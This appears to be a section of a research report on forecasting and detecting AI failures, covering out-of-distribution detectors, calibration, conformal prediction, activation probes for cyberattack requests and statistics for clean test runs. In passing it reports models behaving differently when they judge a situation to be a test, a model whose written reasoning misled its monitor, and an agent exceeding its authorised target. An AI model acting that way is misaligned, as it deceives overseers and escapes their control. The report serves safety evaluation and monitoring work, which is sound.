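Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and a person can check the 10% of answers with the highest predicted risk. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the checker would see about 45% of the wrong answers at an AUC of 0.84 and about 32% at 0.75. Both are much better than the 10% that random checking would find, but most wrong answers would still go unchecked.

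Most of the 18 scales are ordinary human concepts, and they predicted success when researchers measured a model's level on each scale separately. Such concepts therefore need not mislead, although people tend to infer one ability from another. But the experiment covered questions with gradable answers, not agents working for hours, and it did not test whether models keep to a rule. The researchers leave extending the scales to safety for later work.

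Language models can also make forecasts themselves. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated an AI agent's success rate on cybersecurity tests from its description and the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. These forecasts were of average success, for agents similar to known ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) warns that good results on the questions a tester has tried often do not carry over to a particular new question, even in the same data set.

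Like human intuition, models' predictions about their own success can help decide what to test first, but they can't establish that the case ranked most likely to succeed is safe. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on 1,140 programming tasks, and most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. In November 2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* reported that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra substantially overestimated its ability to settle 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis, but was useful for ranking which ones it was likely to settle.

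Another method forecasts rare behaviour from a sample in which it never occurs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester with access to these numbers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose that this probability is above 1 in 10,000 for 1 request in 100, and above 1 in 1,000 for 1 request in 1,000. If the pattern continues, it will be above 1 in 10 for 1 request in 100,000, or about ten requests in every million. Running 1,000 test requests once each would almost certainly not produce the harmful answer. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing and on real requests resembling the sample. The tester also has to know which harmful answer to look for.

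### People are uneven too

A third position is that the contrast with people is overstated. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) considers it odd to fault models for errors on problems that most people could not reason through perfectly either. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that nobody is equally good at everything, and that a model only looks jagged compared with the human pattern. They express performance on each task as a distance from the human average:

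z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Jaggedness is the standard deviation of z across tasks, after limiting extreme values. In an example with two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, for a jaggedness of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, and jaggedness fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, but researchers could use the measure to check whether models are becoming more even across tasks.

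Data that Mineault and colleagues use against AI can also support this third position. They fitted curves to METR's measurements of how success rates fall on tasks that take people longer. Anthropic's Mythos completes half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of those that take about three hours. If its curve also holds for short tasks, Mythos would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. Human success falls more slowly, which Mineault and colleagues count as a strength. But the human curve implies that people who completed half of the 90-minute tasks completed only about 80% of the four-minute ones. The figures for very short tasks are extrapolations, so they only give reason to doubt that people are reliable at every easy task.

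People also make mistakes that models don't. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, always guessing red is right 70% of the time, while guessing red on 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), every model tested chose the better strategy in a problem of this kind, but only 30% of people did.

However, people can still predict uneven errors if they tend to make the same ones. *CogGym* (2026) compared average judgements in 15 psychology experiments. New human participants' results accounted for 84% of the variation in the original participants' answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accounted for 62%. People can use themselves as a rough model of other people, but this works less well for an AI. The third position is therefore right about human error, but it does not justify inferring that an AI that solves hard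 problems will also solve easy ones.

### The record of predictions

The safety failures described earlier in this report offer another test of the three positions, because some people wrote down their expectations beforehand.

| Failure | What people expected beforehand | Who was surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Hostile users would disguise inputs, as spammers did | Researchers who found that invisible changes were enough |
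| Goal misgeneralisation | A system could stay capable but pursue the wrong goal | Probably few specialists |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning could weaken refusals | Most researchers, including those who found it |
| Constraint loss | A summary could omit instructions | Users such as Summer Yue |
| Simulation incidents | Models could reason in biased ways and act recklessly | Anthropic |

Adversarial examples posed a familiar kind of threat through an unfamiliar mechanism. Morris and colleagues recall that the 2013 paper on the discovery described neural networks as having "nonintuitive characteristics and intrinsic blind spots". Once researchers knew about the problem, they could predict further cases. Wang and colleagues suspected that superhuman skill would not remove such blind spots, so they looked for a weakness in KataGo. They found one, the ring attack, but only with a computer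 search.

Goal misgeneralisation is the clearest success for theory. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, before Langosco and colleagues produced it in CoinRun. The theory specified the conditions well enough to design a test, but not which substitute goal an agent would learn.

No one is known to have predicted emergent misalignment. Qi and colleagues had found weakened refusals in 2023, but that is a very different failure. Before publishing their result, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible findings that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings highly surprising. Asking beforehand matters because many people, once they know a result, feel they would have expected it.

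Agent developers must have expected compaction to lose instructions, because they had built in safeguards such as OpenClaw's separate memory file. But they had not measured which rules would disappear or how often, and users like Yue had little reason to think about summaries.

Before the simulation incidents, Anthropic knew about its models' biased reasoning and recklessness but did not foresee the situation that would make these tendencies dangerous. In the incidents, models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved worse, whereas a common worry about safety tests had been that a model would recognise a test and behave better than in real use.

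In four of the five cases, someone had at least partly foreseen the general kind of failure, but no one predicted the particular incident or behaviour that later drew attention. The list leaves out predicted failures that never occurred and those that developers prevented because someone predicted them, so four in five is not a success rate for prediction.

The most useful predictions for safety specify the conditions that make a failure likely, because a tester can create those conditions. For example, a tester can now predict that an agent is at risk of breaking a rule if the user states the rule once at the start, the session is long enough for compaction, and a competent assistant would not guess the rule. "The agent may forget instructions" is too vague to test, and nobody could have predicted a detail as specific as which email Yue's agent would delete first.

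### What a hazard review can do with this

A hazard review is a structured attempt to list what could go wrong before a system goes into use. Reviewers can start with the known kinds of failure and work out the conditions under which each could occur in their system. Questions about mechanisms work better here than questions about character. Asking whether an email agent is careful leads to a guess, but reviewers can ask what other behaviour would have earned it the same reward in training and then test for that behaviour.

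Reviewers should require separate evidence that a system can do an easy task, even if it can do a harder one. For an easy but critical step, such as copying a dose into a prescription, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The tests should include repeated runs of the same case. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models on automating assessments and found that several were flawless in one run and failed completely in another.

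The choice of reviewers affects which hazards a review finds. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a model's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin with decisions about data or release. A review therefore needs someone who knows how the system was trained and how its software handles memory. A second AI model can suggest further hazards, but it may miss the same ones as the first. In the medical genetics test, models from different developers gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

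Reviewers can also find out how good their own predictions are. Before each test, they write down the probability p that the system will fail, and afterwards they record the outcome o as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

A lower score is better, and a reviewer who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A reviewer who gives each of ten tests a 5% chance of failure scores about 0.27 if three of them fail, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. Over many tests, the scores show which reviewers, and which ways of thinking about the system, deserve weight when judging cases that nobody can test.

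Finally, two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed by working separately and comparing lists. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two teams have found 25 hazards, so about five are probably missing. The calculation assumes that one team's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the other team found it. People who share concepts will tend to find and miss the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. In 2024, two teams reviewing a plan to fine-tune a model on insecure code might have produced nearly identical lists and concluded that they had missed almost nothing, even though neither list included emergent misalignment.

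## Detecting failures while the system is running

Hazards that no review team listed will first appear while the system is in use, so the operator needs a way to notice them. One approach is to flag inputs unlike those in the training data and pass them to a person. MYCIN could flag a bacterium missing from its database, but a neural network has no such list to check. Tests that compare whole datasets also can't judge a single new input.

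### Three ways to score an input

A detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The miss rate is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that also pass. Here, the AUC, used earlier for the sepsis model, is the probability that a familiar input scores higher than an out-of-distribution one.

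The simplest score comes from a classifier's own output. For each class k, the network computes a number f_k(x), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used a classifier's highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, as a score for detecting such examples. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the score separated test images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUC of 0.95. The score is better for ranking inputs than for measuring confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but the score still separated noise from real digits with an AUC of 0.90 because the digits usually scored even higher.

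The score did much worse on inputs close to the training data. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, gave its top label an average probability of 93% on text from weblogs, and the AUC was only 0.61.

Checking for low confidence can also fail to detect inputs very far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of network that divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top two logits keeps growing with distance. If the gap grows by 0.1 per unit, for example, it reaches 5 after 50 units. With two classes, the top probability is then 99.3%, and it approaches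 100% further out. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but a faulty sensor can produce readings far beyond anything in the training data.

Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 4 give the same top probability, 99.5%, as logits of 5, −1 and −1. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

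E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The detector uses −E(x), which is about 10 for the first set of logits and 5 for the second. Training raises the logit of the right class on training examples, so familiar inputs tend to have a high −E. In one comparison, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but −E values of 11.19 and 7.11.

Across six collections of unfamiliar images, the energy score reduced the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. On photographs of textures, it reduced the miss rate from 59% to 53% but worsened the AUC from 0.885 to 0.852. The energy score fails when an unfamiliar input produces a large logit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that it did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures, perhaps because stripes are strong evidence for a class such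 as zebras. In the paper's tests of 14 ImageNet models, scores based on logits, including energy, missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

A third score looks one step further back in the network, at the features φ(x) from which it computes the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance from these features to the nearest class:

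d(x) = min over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they normally vary around the class averages. The detector raises an alarm when d(x) is large. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A departure of 5 from the average adds 25 to the distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second, which often varies by that much.

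The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same size and shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) showed that this is badly wrong for some networks. On one set of unfamiliar images, the miss rate was 31.3% for a network that roughly fitted the assumption and 58.2% for one that did not, although the second was the better classifier. In the second network, inputs with small feature values got a small distance whether or not they were familiar. This also explains why such detectors often miss a completely black image, which produces small feature values. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length improved detection consistently across 44 models.

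Rescaling cannot add a feature that the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

### The question a detector answers

Li and colleagues argue that these methods do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution, which is what their users want to know. Scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and scores based on features measure whether its internal description of the input is unusual. Either can happen with a familiar input, and an out-of-distribution input may cause neither. For example, a photograph that contains several objects may leave a classifier unsure even if its training data included thousands of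 similar photographs. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUC for telling them apart was only about 0.6.

People easily mistake a classifier's low confidence for a sign that it has recognised an input as new, because in a person uncertainty and noticing novelty usually go together. Someone who knew cats but had never seen a dog would probably notice that a dog was a strange cat. A classifier's low confidence means only that no available label clearly outscored the rest, and the classifier was not trained to judge whether an input is new.

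The usual remedies help in some cases. Developers can train the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images, but in one experiment this reduced its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by over 10%. They can also add an "anything else" class. A network trained to put cups and skyscrapers in this class also put bottles and cans there, but it did not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines, one of its ordinary classes. Larger models learn more distinguishing features, but slowly. On the hardest comparison, even a detector trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar images could not fully separate them from familiar ones using the features of the largest model tested.

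Flagging unfamiliar inputs is also useful only if the system is more likely to make mistakes on them. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on MultiNLI, the sentence-comparison task described earlier, on sentence pairs from another collection that uses the same task. The detectors failed to flag over 95% of these pairs as unfamiliar, but that was the right outcome for any pairs the model judged correctly. An operator should therefore measure how many of the system's errors a detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar inputs.

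### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare, as with the medical test in the screening programme. Suppose one input in 1,000 is out of distribution, and the detector flags 95% of those inputs and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it then correctly flags 95 and raises 4,995 false alarms, as the first column of the table shows.

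| Per 100,000 inputs, 100 of them out of distribution | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution inputs caught | 95 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.9% | 50% |

The second column assumes that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread. For half of the detector's alarms to be correct, the operator has to accept missing half of the out-of-distribution inputs. Under the same assumption, this detector has an AUC of 0.99, better than nearly every result above. The AUC doesn't reflect the problem because it doesn't depend on how rare out-of-distribution inputs are.

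A person who has to review about fifty false alarms for each real one will probably stop reading them carefully. But an input that sets off the detector is still 19 times as likely as an average one to be out of distribution, which can justify an automatic response that takes little compute, such as running a second check. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 27% of the inputs that both checks flagged would be out of distribution. Two scores calculated from the same network are unlikely to be independent, however, so the second check should use different information.

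### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a 2022 paper in which they had asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. Let D be a mixture of familiar and out-of-distribution inputs, S a set of n familiar training examples, and A(S) the detector that algorithm A produces from them. The risk R_D counts both kinds of error: misclassifying familiar inputs and failing to flag the others. Detection is learnable if, for every allowed mixture D,

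average over S of [R_D(A(S)) − the lowest possible R_D] ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and "lowest possible" refers to the set of detectors under consideration. In other words, with enough familiar data, the algorithm must come close to the best available detector whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible without restrictions on D. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a mail system's training data include a few very long emails. Flagging long emails is the best policy if all the out-of-distribution emails turn out to be long, but not if they all turn out to be short. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must produce the same detector, which cannot be the best one for both. Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for some cases in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

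The theorems rule out a universal detector, but not good detectors under narrower conditions. Fang and colleagues identify several such conditions, including when images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by weakening the definition of learnability. Roughly, the weaker definition allows the amount of data an algorithm needs to depend on the case, whereas the stricter one requires a single amount to be enough for all cases.

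Operators should therefore specify which departures from the training data matter and build a detector for each. If an office's spam filter was trained on English and French mail, for example, a language identification program can find messages in German. That program would miss a new kind of fraud written in English, which needs its own detector.

### Confidence and calibration

Instead of asking whether an input is unusual, an operator can ask whether the answer is likely to be right and use the system's stated confidence as a guide. This works if the system is calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure sorts N answers into groups B_s by confidence and averages the gaps:

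calibration error = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) · |accuracy in B_s − average confidence in B_s|

A model's confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. In the Michigan hospitals, 7% of stays involved sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a 7% risk would have been perfectly calibrated there, but doctors could not have used its scores to decide whom to treat first.

Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-back data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Temperature-scaled models were well calibrated on undistorted images, but their calibration error increased substantially as the distortions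 grew stronger. If, for example, accuracy drops from 90% to 60% while average confidence drops only from 90% to 85%, the calibration error is at least 25 percentage points.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated on unfamiliar data, and five networks gave most of the benefit. This makes sense because networks that agree on familiar images may disagree on distorted ones, which lowers the average confidence. Averaging helps less when all the networks have learned the same shortcut. The comparison predates today's language models, but its main lesson still applies to them, which is that good calibration on familiar data does not establish good calibration on unfamiliar data.

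### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction replaces a confidence score with a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer takes n calibration examples with known answers and scores how poorly the model's output fits each right answer, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. For a coverage probability of 1 − α, the developer sorts these scores in ascending order and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new input, the method returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

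With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. This holds for any model, although an inaccurate one will produce large sets.

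The proof holds only if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. If a group that makes up 5% of the work gets 50% coverage and the rest gets 92%, overall coverage is still about 90%.

Changing a model's settings can break exchangeability, just as a shift in the data does. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on difficult multiple-choice questions, with a target coverage of 90%. It varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer, and the numerical precision of the weights, which operators often reduce to save memory. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings were the same for calibration and use. When only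 the settings differed, it averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and the right answer's logit is 2 below the wrong one's. The right answer has a probability of 27% at a temperature of 2, but less than 2% at a temperature of 0.5. If a threshold calibrated at the higher temperature admits any answer above 20%, it will include the right answer at that temperature but exclude it at the lower one, even though the question and the trained model are the same.

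The effect varied in size and direction between models and data sets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. An operator who doesn't know which settings will be used can calibrate for each one separately and use the most permissive threshold. This restores the guarantee for all the settings tested but produces larger prediction sets.

Other models' answers can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a model saw its peers unanimously choose a wrong answer. This matters for systems in which several agents discuss a question and act without human review if they seem certain.

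Reweighting the calibration examples can restore some of the lost coverage. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, and reports better coverage than the standard method when the subject changes. Like reweighting old test results, this requires some calibration examples that resemble the new inputs.

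### Signals inside the model

An operator with access to a model's activations can look for signs of trouble before the model answers. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations x as a combination of many candidate "concepts", only a few of which should be active at once:

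z = max(0, W·x + b), with the reconstruction x̂ = D·z

W, b and D are learned, and z_i is the strength of concept i. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active concepts. If an input is unlike the training data, the autoencoder should need more concepts to describe it, reconstruct it poorly, or both. The researchers combined these signs in one score:

F(x) = |x − x̂|² / s + Σ_i z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

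Here s is the typical reconstruction error, and p_i is how often concept i was active in training. A concept active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one active half the time has a weight of zero, so rare concepts raise the score most.

Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories that contained no typing errors. When they then put one error in every word, the number of active concepts in the model rose by nearly 30%. They also tested two larger models on general knowledge questions with errors in 5% of the words. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a newer reasoning model, dropped from 91.3% to 86.5%. More concepts also became active in Llama, but the researchers could not examine the internals of GPT-5-thinking-nano.

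These differences are averages, but a detector has to judge each input separately. With errors in half the words, the average score in the small model rose only from 527.9 to 568.7. With errors in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped so heavily with those of clean text that no threshold could have separated the two groups well. The new score had almost no correlation with Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that it captures different information and could serve as a second check.

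Probes, the simple classifiers that read activations, detect something more specific. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into use. Running them takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

Probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

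| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long requests | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score +5 each and all others score −1. In a request of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the probe raises an alarm. In a request of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. The attention probe can give important tokens more weight, but its weights still spread over the whole text.

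Taking the single highest score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a very long harmless text is more likely to contain a high-scoring token. One such probe missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of ordinary long requests. The redesigned probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

To account for the base-rate problem, Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. They also combined the two kinds of detector, using the probe for clear cases and sending the remaining requests, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

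The redesign worked because the researchers knew that long requests would be a problem and could test for them. The redesign made little difference to attacks disguised as stories, which also differed from the short requests used for training.

### Confident errors

All methods that rely on confidence assume that a model is less confident when it hasn't learned the answer. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a case where this assumption fails. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained language models on the profiles of half of these people, then asked the models about people who were not in the training data.

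When the correlation between surnames and birthplaces (ρ) was zero, some detectors could distinguish facts the model had learned from ones it had made up. At ρ = 0.9, most of them failed. A model that has learned to associate surnames ending in "kov" with Russian birthplaces can produce a birthplace for any new person with that kind of surname, with about the same confidence as for a person in its training data. Linear probes on the model's activations also became less accurate, so the problem was not limited to the model's stated confidence.

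Training the models to answer "I don't know" also became less effective as the correlation grew stronger, and they guessed more often when asked about unknown people. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

To check this on real models, Wang and colleagues used factual questions and measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten runs. This is weak evidence on its own, because answers with a strong association may also be right more often. The stronger evidence comes from two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model. On the questions with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

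Wang and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified class of models, this follows from generalising well. With enough data, such a model becomes confident wherever the correlation holds, including on cases that were not in its training data. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to monitor, but it could not answer new questions.

This is the most worrying result for safety because shortcuts cause many of the failures that operators most need to detect. If the pneumonia classifier relies on a metal token and a new hospital uses the same token for different patients, the token will look familiar and the classifier will probably be confident. A detector is then least likely to raise an alarm when the shortcut misleads the model.

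### Testing the detector

Developers fit a detector's threshold, and often its learned features or weights, to the data they have, just as they do with the system it monitors. When new data differs from that data, both can therefore fail together. Language models that act as monitors have the same weakness. For example, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor that was reviewing its actions.

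Operators should therefore test a detector as they would any other learned system. They can leave one kind of unfamiliar input out of its development and use that kind only for testing. They need to repeat the tests whenever the model, its temperature or its numerical precision changes. They can also plant known test cases in live operation. If a detector is supposed to catch 95% of them and the operator plants 60 a week, it should catch about 57. It would catch 50 or fewer by chance in less than 1% of weeks, so a count that low would be a good reason to investigate.

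Planted cases cover only failures someone has thought of. To look for others, the operator also has to check a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm, because failures the detector misses don't raise one.

Some failures involve no unusual input. After compaction, Summer Yue's agent probably received an ordinary summary of a routine email task, with one sentence missing. A detector that compared this text with the training data would have had little to flag. A few lines of conventional software could have checked whether the words "don't action until I tell you to" were still in the context. Such a check has no learned parts that a distribution shift could disable, but someone has to anticipate that the sentence might disappear.

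## Deciding whether a system may be used, and limiting the harm if it fails

Some failures will get past both the tests and the detectors. Whoever approves a system therefore has to judge how often it could still fail, given the evidence, and how much damage a failure could do.

### What a clean test result establishes

The reasoning about thirty clean runs on a toy inbox applies to any number n of independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of n trials without a failure drops to 5%:

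(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. After 300 trials without a failure, an AI system's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 30,000, it could be as high as 0.01%, so an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month might still fail about once a month.

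One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer fixes the fault, the earlier trials no longer count, because they tested the old version.

The bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. If 2% of the work is of a kind missing from the trials, the system could fail on all of that 2%, so the overall bound is about 3% after 300 trials without a failure and still about 2% after 30,000.

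The trials must also be independent. If 300 runs use only ten different inboxes, and the agent always behaves the same way with a given inbox, they amount to ten trials and the bound is 26%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean trials cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but 50 trials without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 6%, and 3,000 with a rate as high as 0.1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied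 and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that without a count or a rounding rule, a reported 0% may not mean that there were no failures.

For very rare harms, even the largest feasible number of trials may not be enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a version of this, but notes that the result depends on what the testers count as harm. A stricter rule that also counts borderline cases gives a higher rate, which a test can measure. For an email agent, testers could count every attempt at a forbidden deletion, including attempts the software blocked.

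More trials do not help if the system behaves differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### How failure accumulates over long tasks

METR describes an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a given probability. The length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. Its central quantity is the hazard rate λ, the rate at which an agent fails per hour of human work, given that it has not failed so far. If λ is constant, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

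S(t) = e^(−λt)

The task length an agent completes 80% of the time is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 (about 0.32) times the length it completes 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

Mineault and colleagues estimate that the ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos and 0.04 for people. The Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), is a common way to describe such cases. Here s sets the scale, and the hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is less than 1. A ratio of 0.2 gives a k of about 0.70, and a ratio of 0.04 gives about 0.35. The table applies these values to a 16-hour median.

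| | Constant hazard (0.32) | Recent models (0.2) | People (0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length completed 80% of the time | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 38 minutes |
| Failures per 100 hours, up to that length | 4.3 | 7.0 | 35 |
| Failures per 100 hours, from there to 16 hours | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 25% | 32% | 41% |

A lower ratio means a shorter 80% length. Because the median is the same in all three columns, it also means a falling hazard, with more failures early on and fewer later. The advantage appears only on tasks longer than the median, so it doesn't help someone approving a system for short, critical tasks.

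Ord has since accepted that the hazard probably falls, but he notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well have 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. The ratio of 0.2 is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the median stayed the same, doubling the 80% horizon would raise the ratio from 0.2 to 0.4, which would suggest a rising hazard.

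Even a reliable ratio of 0.2 would not establish that an agent becomes safer as it works. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a ratio is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant at 10 failures per 100 hours on hard tasks and 1 per 100 hours on easy ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. The average hazard starts at 5.5 failures per 100 hours. After 20 hours, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average over the remaining tasks is only 2.3, although the hazard within each task hasn't changed. Tasks do differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third.

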